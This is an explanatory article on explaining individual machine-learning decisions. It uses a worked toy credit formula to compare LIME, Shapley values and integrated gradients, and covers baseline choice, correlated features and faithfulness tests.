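# Explaining individual machine-learning decisions: feature importance, simpler models and their limits

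## What does it mean to explain one machine decision?

When a bank refuses a loan, it often bases the decision on a score that a computer calculated from the application. The rule that produces the score is called a model. In machine learning, developers fit this rule to the records of past borrowers, both those who repaid and those who did not, instead of writing it by hand. Each input to the model, such as income or the age of a bank account, is called a feature. The lender chooses a threshold that separates the scores it will accept from those it will not. Hospitals use similar models to flag patients, and courts in the United States consult them in bail and parole decisions.

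Explaining a machine decision means telling someone why it came out as it did. This is easy for a short rule but harder for a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses that term both for a function too complicated for any person to follow and for one that its owner keeps secret. Disclosure ends the secrecy but does little to make a complicated function understandable. For example, Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, used public data to train a credit model that takes in eleven facts about a loan application and returns a probability of default, with the threshold at 0.362. The model contains 1,650 decision trees, a neural network, and a second small network that merges their outputs. A person could have all of its code and still not know why a given applicant landed above the threshold.

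### A lender small enough to check by hand

These ideas are easier to test with an invented lender that scores applicants on three yes/no features: regular income (A), low debt (B) and long credit history (C). Each feature counts as 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. The lender approves anyone who scores 600 or more.

Score = 300 + 200A + 100B + 100C + 200AB

Every applicant starts with 300 points. A regular income adds 200, low debt adds 100 and a long credit history adds 100. The last term applies only when A and B are both 1, so an applicant with both a regular income and low debt gets 200 extra points. A lender could defend this bonus on the grounds that a steady income is worth more when little of it goes to repaying old debts. With three yes-or-no features, there are only eight kinds of applicant.

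| Regular income (A) | Low debt (B) | Long credit history (C) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 300 | refusal |
| no | no | yes | 400 | refusal |
| no | yes | no | 400 | refusal |
| no | yes | yes | 500 | refusal |
| yes | no | no | 500 | refusal |
| yes | no | yes | 600 | approval |
| yes | yes | no | 800 | approval |
| yes | yes | yes | 900 | approval |

The applicant in the third row has low debt but nothing else in her favor. She scores 400, and the lender refuses her.

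Suppose she asks how many points she lost by not having a regular income. Because her debt is low, the answer is 400, since an income would have added its own 200 points and the extra 200. Someone with high debt would lose only 200, so one could argue that the extra points are partly due to low debt. The formula doesn't specify how to divide them between income and debt. Real models contain many such combinations. Pratama and Tseng report that in their model, a higher income raised the estimated risk when the loan was large and lowered it otherwise.

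### Explaining a decision and describing a model

A local explanation covers a single decision, such as "You had no regular income, and with one you would have scored 800." A global explanation describes the whole model, as in "Nobody without a regular income gets a loan here, and those who have one also need low debt or a long credit history." Both are true of the toy lender, but a true global explanation can still mislead about an individual. Income carries the most points in this model, yet the lender also refuses applicants who have a regular income and nothing else, and their income is not the reason. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) write in *How do I fool you?* that local explanations suit a decision-maker who reviews every case, while global ones suit whoever has to vet the model before it goes into use.

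Explanations also differ in where they come from. The formula above is an interpretable model because anyone can redo the sum. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. When a model's structure doesn't allow this, developers use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. This is often a feature attribution, a set of numbers meant to measure how much each feature contributed to one output. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are well-known methods for computing one.

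Rudin objects to post-hoc explanation on principle. A separate explanation that matched the black box completely would make the black box unnecessary, so every such explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who receives it cannot tell which group her case belongs to. An interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which Rudin considers faithful.

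Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are less trusting. They argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be verified like any other. Their example is attention, a set of weights that some language models place on the words of a text. Researchers took these weights as a readable record of what mattered, until later experiments cast doubt on that reading. The two positions are probably closer than they sound. A person can check a five-term sum without an experiment, but there is more room for doubt when the part a person can read is further removed from the calculation that produces the output.

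### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg are mainly concerned with two properties of explanations that people tend to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either one without the other. For instance, developers can train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and then use it to give reasons for a model's decisions. The training rewards text that resembles a human reason, whether or not it matches what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation is most dangerous when someone acts on it believing it is faithful, as a judge might when a model rates a defendant likely to reoffend.

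Pratama and Tseng scored the features of one loan application with standard attribution methods, then had a small language model turn the top four into two or three sentences. The applicant was 34, earned $92,000, rented, and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The credit model estimated a 94% chance of default. According to the generated text, the risk was high because of the applicant's age, income and home ownership status, and the venture purpose raised it further.

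The text reads well, but in the attributions age, income and purpose all *lowered* the risk, and the text leaves out the size of the loan, which was the largest factor by a wide margin. Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model relied on common assumptions about credit, which would also help explain why the result sounds right. This is one case with one small model, and they do not claim a failure rate from it. They checked the text against the attributions, not against the credit model itself, so their check would miss any error in the attributions.

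Someone can also design a plausible explanation to hide how a classifier makes decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a bail classifier that used race and gender, then generated an explanation of it from rules that left both out and relied on features such as earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Such rules can closely reproduce the classifier's decisions if the features they use carry enough information about race. In a study with experts from law and criminal justice, participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier if they saw this explanation than if they saw the classifier's own rules.

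ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a simple model to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting rearrest in the US justice system. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which both correlate with race. So a simple model's agreement with another model's outputs, which researchers call fidelity, is weak evidence about which features the other model used.

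People's ratings of explanations would not expose any of this, because they measure plausibility. Checking whether people do better work with the explanations would not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the grounds for its answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation and so would make better choices about when to rely on the system, even though none of the highlights show how the model reached its answer. Human testimony has a related weakness, because people can give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes someone had covertly manipulated, as *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points out.

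A yes-or-no standard of faithfulness would be of little use, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for grading faithfulness by degree, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the same view.

We can't grade an explanation without knowing what it claims, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this is often left open. Suppose a toy applicant with none of the three features scores 300, and her refusal is explained as "no regular income". The explanation is true if it means that the missing income was enough for a refusal whatever else the file contained, since nobody without an income scores above 500. It is false if it means that the refusal depended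 on the missing income, because with an income she would have scored 500 and the lender would still have refused her. Shanklin and colleagues show that standard tests of faithfulness rely on different readings of this kind, and that two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### What the model used, whether it was right, and what to do next

A faithful explanation describes what the model used to make its decision. People who ask why the lender refused them often also want to know other things, such as whether the decision was right.

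If the applicant with 400 points does have a regular income but a clerk left it off the file, "no regular income" accurately explains a wrong decision. Such errors may be common. Rudin notes that COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. Even with correct data, the decision may still be wrong because the model predicts repayment badly or uses a feature that it should not. Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. The missing income lowered this applicant's score, but that does not show that she would have defaulted.

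A refusal notice could be accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision, as Pratama and Tseng observe. In their model, the applicant's record of past defaults ranked sixteenth of seventeen coded inputs, but past defaults help determine the loan grade, which ranked second. A notice based on the attributions would leave out the defaults.

A true reason for a decision does not always show the applicant how to reverse it. Our 400-point applicant's lack of a long credit history did lower her score, but a long history would raise it only to 500, which is not enough to change the decision. A regular income would raise it to 800, which is enough. A change that the affected person can make and that would reverse the decision is called recourse.

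Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives an example from the rules for US public housing. A family has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which bars admission. A language model given the rules and the application explained the refusal by citing the assets. That is correct, but a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again because of the home. The toy applicant who scores 300 is in much the same position, since an income would not get her approved unless she also had low debt or a long history. Arunkumar V collected explanations from 20 language models for refusals with more than one reason. Among the explanations that covered a true reason in full, 37% cited nothing whose change would have reversed the refusal. The refusals came from fixed rule systems, and Arunkumar V sampled the cases from all possible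 combinations of facts, so the figure does not measure how often real applicants meet the problem.

### Who is asking

An applicant needs an explanation she can act on. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), people affected by a decision want to seek recourse or contest the outcome. The refused applicant in the toy example needs to learn that her file shows no regular income, so that she can correct it if it is wrong, and that an income would have been enough. She may also want to know whether the system discriminates against people like her, and *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) describes this as an expectation of affected groups. A local explanation answers this question poorly because it describes one case, while discrimination is usually a pattern across many. According to *Information That Matters* (2024), current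 explanations rarely meet the needs of affected people.

The decision-maker, here a loan officer, has to judge how far to rely on the score. A doctor who uses a risk model has to make the same judgment. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* suggests that she would want an overview of the system when she starts using it, and the reasons for a patient's score when she treats that patient. If those reasons are medically irrelevant, she has grounds to set the score aside. If the explanation is unfaithful to the model, she loses this check without noticing.

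Developers want to find faults. A model may give a wrong answer because it relies on a feature that only happened to correlate with the outcome in the training data. Shanklin and colleagues point out that an unfaithful explanation leads developers to fix the wrong thing. Plausibility in itself is of no use to developers, and they can read a list of seventeen signed numbers that would mean little to an applicant.

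A regulator asks whether the lender follows the rules, which may include a duty to give applicants accurate reasons. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on financial supervision, connects explainability with accountability, compliance and consumer trust. To check compliance, a regulator needs documentation of the whole model and a way to test whether the reasons sent to applicants are faithful to the model, because a lender with something to hide could send every applicant a notice that sounds reasonable.

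These roles are less separate in practice. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews that contradicted the assumption of clearly distinct audiences, and in which people asked for local and global explanations together. For example, a loan officer who must pass the reasons on to a customer needs an account faithful enough to base a judgement on and simple enough to explain in conversation.

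## How is a feature's importance for one decision computed?

Any feature attribution for the toy lender has to divide the 200 extra points between income and low debt. LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients do this in different ways. The differences are easiest to see in a single case, here the refused applicant with 400 points, for whom A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0.

### LIME: fitting a straight line near the case

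*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining any model that users can run on inputs they choose. A complicated function often looks roughly straight over a short enough stretch, so a linear model, which adds a fixed number of points per feature, may describe the original model well near one case even if it fails elsewhere. The method has four steps.

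1. Make many altered copies of the case by switching off random parts of it. For a text, each copy lacks some of the words. For an image, some patches turn grey.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. With a small σ, distant copies count for almost nothing.
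4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, with at most K features so that a person can read it. A regression technique called Lasso picks the features, and an ordinary weighted fit then sets their weights. Those weights are the explanation.

The toy lender has only eight kinds of applicant, so we can run the formula on all of them instead of a sample. We keep all three features and let D² be the number of features in which a copy differs from our applicant.

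If the neighbourhood is very wide, all eight rows count equally. Half of the applicants with a regular income have low debt, so the weight of an income is its own 200 points plus half of the extra 200, or 300. Similarly, low debt has a weight of 200 and a long credit history has a weight of 100. If the neighbourhood is very narrow, the fit depends on the copies that differ from her in only one feature. An income would take her from 400 to 800, so its weight is 400. Without low debt she would drop to 300, and with a long history she would rise to 500, so those two features each have a weight of 100.

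| Width of the neighbourhood | Regular income (A) | Low debt (B) | Long credit history (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| σ = 1 | 346 | 154 | 100 |
| Very narrow | 400 | 100 | 100 |

The weights on A and B add up to 500 at every width, so σ only divides the 200 extra points between them here. Nothing about the lender determines which division to use. The widest setting describes what the features are worth across all applicants, but its line gives our applicant 450 points instead of 400 and is also off by 50 points on every other row. The narrowest setting describes her situation exactly. In a real application, though, a very narrow neighbourhood leaves few copies with any weight, so the fit may depend on a handful of random draws.

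Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the user a measure of how well the line fits the copies. They warn that no linear model will be faithful if the model being explained bends sharply even close to the case. They add that the parts LIME switches on and off may be the wrong ones. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" relies on the colour of the whole picture, which no set of patches can express.

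LIME can still find faults that aren't apparent from accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The method is also fairly fast. Using 5,000 altered copies, it took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a model with 1,000 decision trees, although one output of a large image network took about ten minutes.

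Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME sets its weighting and its complexity penalty by rule of thumb. As a result, the weights it gives to features need not add up to any particular total, which is a serious gap if the purpose is to account for a whole score.

### Shapley values: averaging over every order

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns together among its members. For a machine decision, the features take the place of the members. The payoff v(S) is the model's expected output when we know only the features in the set S and have to fill in the others. Suppose we learn the features one at a time. Each new one moves the expected output up or down, by an amount that may depend on what we already know. A feature's Shapley value is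 the average of its movements over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i. |S| is the number of features in S, and n is the total number of features. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the model's output when i joins S.

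Shapley values are the only way of dividing the payoff that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy, and the literature on integrated gradients calls it completeness.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never changes the payoff gets zero.
- *Symmetry*: two features that make the same difference to every set get the same value.
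- *Additivity*: if one payoff is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs.

To apply this to our applicant, we need a rule for the features we don't yet know. The simplest is to average over all eight kinds of applicant and treat them as equally likely. With nothing known, the expected score is 550. Learning that she has no regular income lowers it to 400. Learning next that her debt is low raises it to 450, and learning that she has no long credit history brings it to her actual 400. If her low debt comes first, the expected score rises from 550 to 650, and the missing income then takes away 200 instead of 150, because it also rules out the extra points. The six orders give these movements:

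| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −150 | +50 | −50 |
| A, C, B | −150 | +50 | −50 |
| C, A, B | −150 | +50 | −50 |
| B, A, C | −200 | +100 | −50 |
| B, C, A | −200 | +100 | −50 |
| C, B, A | −200 | +100 | −50 |
| Average | −175 | +75 | −50 |

The averages add up to −150, the gap between 550 and 400. Relative to the average applicant, her missing income lowered her score by 175 points, her missing credit history lowered it by 50, and her low debt raised it by 75.

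Lundberg and Lee coined the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) for Shapley values that use a model's expected output as the payoff. They showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same additive form, and argued that within this form only Shapley values combine local accuracy with two other properties. The first is that absent features get a value of zero. The second, consistency, is that a feature's value must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs.

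This uniqueness claim is wrong as stated. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that adding the features in one fixed order also has all three properties. In the toy case, the order A, B, C would give −150, +50 and −50. To exclude such methods, one must also require symmetry.

Additivity is the least intuitive of the axioms, and Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, question whether it suits models that aren't sums. In their example, a model multiplies several independent features, each with an average of zero, and every feature gets an equal share of the output even if one feature's value is far larger than the rest. The toy lender's extra points have a milder version of the problem. For an applicant who has both an income and low debt, compared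 with one who has neither, the method gives each feature exactly 100 of the 200 extra points. This equal split is a reasonable convention, but it comes from the method rather than the lender.

### Estimating the values for larger models

Computing Shapley values exactly requires a separate average over other applicants for every subset of features. Three features have eight subsets, while the seventeen coded inputs of Pratama and Tseng's credit model have 131,072. Most software therefore estimates the values or uses some special structure in the model.

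A sampling estimate starts with a randomly chosen other applicant and a random order of the features. It replaces the other applicant's values with our applicant's, one at a time in that order, and records how much each replacement changes the score. It then repeats this with new draws and averages the results. In the toy case, a single draw gives income a value of 0, −200 or −400, and the average over many draws approaches −175. The estimate is typically off by nearly 20 points with 100 draws and by about 2 with 10,000.

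Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates all the Shapley values together, which takes fewer runs of the model than estimating each one separately. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the outputs, here for many sets of known features, but it chooses the weights so that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. LIME gives less weight to copies that are further from the case, whereas Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to sets in which almost all or almost none of the features are known. With fifteen features, a set of one or fourteen has a weight of 1/15, while a set of seven or eight has a weight of 1/25,740.

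Decision trees allow an exact calculation. A tree is a series of questions about the features, such as whether income exceeds some amount, and each path through the questions ends in a number called a leaf. Many credit models add up the leaves from hundreds of trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presented a fast, exact method for such models, usually known as TreeSHAP. It works because each leaf depends only on the few features in the questions along its path. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes, for a related algorithm, how to treat each path as a small model, compute the contributions there and add them up. Additivity guarantees that the totals are correct. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) combines many of these explanations of individual decisions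 to describe the whole model.

"Exact" refers to the arithmetic, and the user still has to choose how to fill in unknown features. In the path-dependent version, as defined in *QuadraSHAP* (2026), the algorithm follows the matching branch at each split on a known feature, but at a split on an unknown feature it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. The other version fills in unknown features using an explicit set of background cases.

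*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports that the path-dependent version is the most widely used because it is fast, even though it can give different explanations for trees that compute the same thing. Suppose one tree tests income first and another tests debt first, but each applicant gets the same score from both. When income is unknown, the method averages over all past borrowers in the first tree, but only over those with the applicant's level of debt in the second. If income and debt are related, the attributions will differ. Users may not notice that they have chosen this version. According to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), the popular tree library XGBoost has it built in, and the SHAP software package limits the other version to 100 background cases.

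### Gradients and integrated gradients

For neural networks, the gradient provides importance scores with less computation. It measures how fast the output changes when one input changes very slightly, and the software that trains a network already computes such quantities. Colouring each pixel of an image by its gradient gives a map of where the network is sensitive. If we let the toy lender's features take fractional values, the gradients for our applicant are 400, 100 and 100, the same as LIME's weights in the narrowest neighbourhood.

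Sensitivity at one point can be a poor guide to what produced the output. If a score rises with income up to a cap and is flat after that, an applicant above the cap has earned the maximum number of points from her income, but the gradient is zero because a slightly higher income would change nothing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a numerical version, in which the output equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. Moving from x = 0 to x = 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so using it to measure importance would attribute none of that increase to x.

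Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures the sensitivity all the way from a baseline x′ to the case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case. The integral is the average gradient of feature i along this line, and multiplying it by the feature's change from baseline to case gives its attribution. In the example with the cap, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is one half. Since x changes by 2, it gets the full attribution of 1.

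Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), because adding up the small changes along the line from x′ to x gives the total change. Completeness is a weak check, since a method that assigned the whole difference to one arbitrary feature would also pass. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add other conditions, such as requiring that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if they differ internally. The original argument that only integrated gradients meet these conditions had gaps. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others have found counterexamples and offers four corrected sets of axioms.

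On the toy lender, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for any single baseline, because the formula never combines more than two features. They can disagree on other functions, such as a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3), the first number is the smaller one along the straight line from baseline to case, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values give each number half, because the output rises only once both have increased. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

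Integrated gradients need between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, while a Shapley estimate for an image of 100 by 100 pixels needs 10,000 runs of the network for a single order of the features. But integrated gradients require a model whose output changes smoothly, which rules out tree ensembles. The line between the two inputs can also pass through unrealistic ones. For example, if one applicant has a regular income and the other doesn't, the line passes through values between yes and no.

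### Choosing the baseline

We computed the Shapley values above by comparing our applicant with the average of all eight kinds of applicant. We could equally compare her with one particular person, replacing that person's features with hers in every possible order, but the results would be very different.

| Baseline | Baseline score | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight applicants | 550 | −175 | +75 | −50 | −150 |
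| Applicant with all three features | 900 | −400 | 0 | −100 | −500 |
| Applicant with none of them | 300 | 0 | +100 | 0 | +100 |

Every row satisfies the axioms and describes the same applicant and formula, but low debt is worth 75, 0 or 100 points depending on the row. In the last row, her missing income has no effect because the person she is compared with has no income either. With a single baseline, a feature always gets zero if it has the same value in the case and the baseline.

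We can read each row of the table as the answer to a different question. Kumar and colleagues draw on research showing that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The middle row shows why our applicant scored 400 rather than 900, which may be close to what she meant to ask. The first row shows why she scored 400 rather than 550. This is an odd comparison, because no kind of applicant scores 550, and anyone who did would also have been refused. Kumar and colleagues note more generally that an average output may not correspond to any possible case.

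To explain a refusal, it might be more natural to compare her with the people the lender approves. The lender approves three kinds of applicant, whose average score is 767, and compared with them her values are −367, +67 and −67. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything she can't change. A long credit history takes years to build, so we might choose a person with an income, low debt and a short history, who scores 800. The missing income then accounts for all 400 points of the difference. If no single baseline stands out, they suggest drawing many at random and averaging the results, which in the toy case gives −175, +75 and −50 again.

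For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image, so that the attributions add up to roughly the whole output. A loan application has no obvious equivalent, because an applicant with no income, assets or credit history is a very bad risk rather than a neutral one.

The attributions also depend on which output we explain. So far we have explained the applicant's score, but she was refused because it fell below the threshold. To explain the refusal, we can code approval as 1 and refusal as 0 and run the same calculation. Of the 8 kinds of applicant, 3 are approved, so the average is 0.375 and the values for her refusal have to add up to −0.375. They are −0.42 for income, +0.08 for debt and −0.04 for credit history. The missing history accounted for a third of her shortfall in points against the average, but only about a ninth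 of her shortfall in approval, because a long history rarely makes the difference between approval and refusal.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that publish attributions, so that readers can find out which reference case and which rule for absent features were used. A lender that sends applicants a list of reasons makes the same choices, and changing only the reference case could turn low debt from a point in the applicant's favour into an irrelevant factor.

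### What to do about correlated features

In the toy population every combination of features is equally common, so knowing an applicant's debt doesn't help us predict her income. Real features are correlated, so there are two different ways to fill in the ones we don't yet know. We can draw them from the whole population, regardless of what we know about the applicant, which is called the marginal or interventional approach. Or we can draw them only from people who resemble her in the features we do know, which is called the conditional or observational approach. The two approaches give the same result when features are independent.

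To see them come apart, suppose the lender's records also show whether an applicant has a salary account (D). Everyone with a regular income has one and nobody else does. The formula ignores it. Our applicant has no income and so no salary account, and compared with the average applicant her values are:

| How to fill in unknown features | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the known ones | −175 | +75 | −50 | 0 |
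| Conditionally on the known ones | −83 | +67 | −50 | −83 |

With conditional filling, once we learn that she has no salary account, we also know that she has no income. Whichever of the two we learn first therefore changes the expected score, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over all orders, the two features share the loss equally, so the salary account gets 83 points even though it had no effect on the refusal.

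Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling but, because that is hard to compute, approximated it with independent filling. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should have been defined with independent filling. They wrote the paper partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by bringing it closer to its original definition.

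Their argument depends on the difference between observing a value and setting it. If we observe that someone has no salary account, we learn something about her income. If we change only the salary account entry in the model's input, her income and her score stay the same. An explanation of the model should describe the effect of setting the inputs, because the inputs cause the output. How income and salary accounts are related in the outside world doesn't matter. Changing one entry doesn't change the others, so we should fill them in from the whole population.

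Conditional Shapley values can credit a feature the model doesn't use, even though one of the axioms is meant to prevent this. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the payoff v, not to the model. With conditional filling, v depends on the data as well as the formula, so learning about the salary account changes v.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in practice. They trained a linear model on ten features of 442 diabetes patients, and the model used three of them. Conditional filling from the training data gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. Conditional filling is also fragile when the data are sparse. If no other patient has exactly the same value for some feature, such as blood pressure, that value alone is enough to determine all the patient's other features. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten features equally important for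 every patient. Counting patients with similar values as matches can fix this, but someone has to decide how similar they must be, and the attributions depend on that choice.

Independent filling avoids these problems at the price of running the model on people who can't exist. In the example above some of them have a regular income and no salary account. This did no harm because the formula ignores the account, but it can. Suppose the lender's programmers store the extra points as a separate feature E, which is 1 when an applicant has both an income and low debt:

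Score = 300 + 200A + 100B + 100C + 200E

Every real applicant scores the same as before. But independent filling now also mixes in impossible applicants, for whom E is 1 although they have no income, and our applicant's values become −100 for A, +50 for B, −50 for C and −50 for E. Previously, her missing income accounted for −175 points. Kumar and colleagues use the same construction, a feature that is the product of two others, to show a further problem. The toy formula gives impossible applicants a sensible score, but a trained model was not trained on any, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary and still affect the explanation. A developer could even exploit this by making the model behave differently on impossible cases. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates the problem with two correlated features, where many of the points included in the average lie well outside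 the training data.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that each side is right for different tasks. Independent filling is true to the model because it credits only features the model uses, while conditional filling is true to the data because it spreads credit over all features that carry the same information. They tested this on one example of each kind of task.

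Chen and colleagues first trained a linear credit model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set the top-ranked ones to the population average one by one, and watched the predicted risk of default. It fell much faster with the ranking from independent filling. This result is less impressive than it sounds because it was almost guaranteed, as their own explanation implies. In a linear model, the independent Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to the average.

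For the second, they took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional filling recovered more of the 40 true genes than independent filling, because it also assigned importance to genes the model had dropped. A biologist looking for genes to test would want this, since she cares about the disease rather than the model. However, independent filling also did better with a different kind of linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. So anyone who wants to learn about the world may be able to switch to a more suitable model instead of changing the attribution method.

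Conditional filling could help check for discrimination. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicts mortality, and conditional filling still assigned it importance, because waist size and other features carry much of the same information. A lender that removes a protected characteristic from its model could use the same method to look for traces of it. Finding them would show that the model can get the information from other features, but would not show that it discriminates. Chen and colleagues also note that ordinary correlation analysis can find features that stand in for a removed one.

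Kumar and colleagues are more pessimistic and call the choice a "catch-22". Even someone who accepts conditional filling has to decide which features to include. In the toy example, adding the salary account to the list changed the value of low debt from +75 to +67, although the account is unrelated to debt and the formula doesn't use it. Kumar and colleagues imagine two fairness audits of the same model that would produce different numbers because one lists only a sensitive feature and the other also lists a perfect stand-in for it. Conditional filling also requires an estimate of how every possible subset of features relates to the rest, so part of the explanation comes from a second statistical model rather than the one being explained.

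Researchers have proposed compromises. One, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If having an income leads people to open a salary account, income always comes first and the account gets zero. This requires causal knowledge that a lender may not have, and the attributions change with how much of that knowledge is included. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) keeps the interventional approach but restricts it to inputs that resemble real data, so someone has to decide which inputs qualify. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the question as controversial.

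Independent filling seems the better choice for a refused applicant who wants to know how the lender's model scored her application. A salary account can't be a reason for her refusal if the formula doesn't use it, and a notice that listed it would lead her to open an account that wouldn't change her score. The lender would still need to check how its model behaves on the impossible applicants that the calculation creates.

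## Do importance scores show what the model actually used?

A lender can run SHAP or LIME on any refusal and get a list of importance scores. We could test whether the scores are faithful by comparing them with the features the model relied on, but usually nobody knows what those are. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it.

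The toy lender is an exception because we have its formula. We can use the formula to reject an attribution that credits the salary account, but it doesn't determine how to divide the extra points between income and low debt. So even when we can read the whole model, we can reject some attributions without being able to single out one as correct.

Researchers therefore use indirect tests. They delete the features that an attribution ranks highest, retrain the model without them, scramble the model, or plant a feature whose importance they know. Most of the early tests used image classifiers, where the features are pixels and the attribution is a heat map, often called a saliency map. Their results may not apply to loan decisions, because a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, most of them similar to their neighbours, while a loan application may have a dozen features that each mean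 something different.

### Deleting the features that matter

If an attribution is faithful, deleting the features it ranks highest should change the model's output a lot. *Comprehensiveness* measures this change. *Sufficiency* measures how far the output falls short of the original when we keep only the top-ranked features, so a small gap is good. Both tests come from work on text classifiers, where deleting a feature means deleting a word.

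In a toy example, an applicant has all three features and scores 900. Deleting a feature means setting it to 0. Three explanations of her score, each naming two features, perform as follows.

| Features named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only them | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and low debt | 400 | 500 | 800 | 100 |
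| Income and long history | 400 | 500 | 600 | 300 |
| Low debt and long history | 500 | 400 | 500 | 400 |

Comprehensiveness doesn't distinguish between the first two explanations, because deleting income removes the extra points in both cases. The explanation that gives income and low debt scores better on sufficiency, because those two together are enough to earn the extra points.

There are many variants. Some delete features one after another in order of importance and average the drop, and others add noise to the top features instead of deleting them. All of them take little compute, because they only require running the model a few more times.

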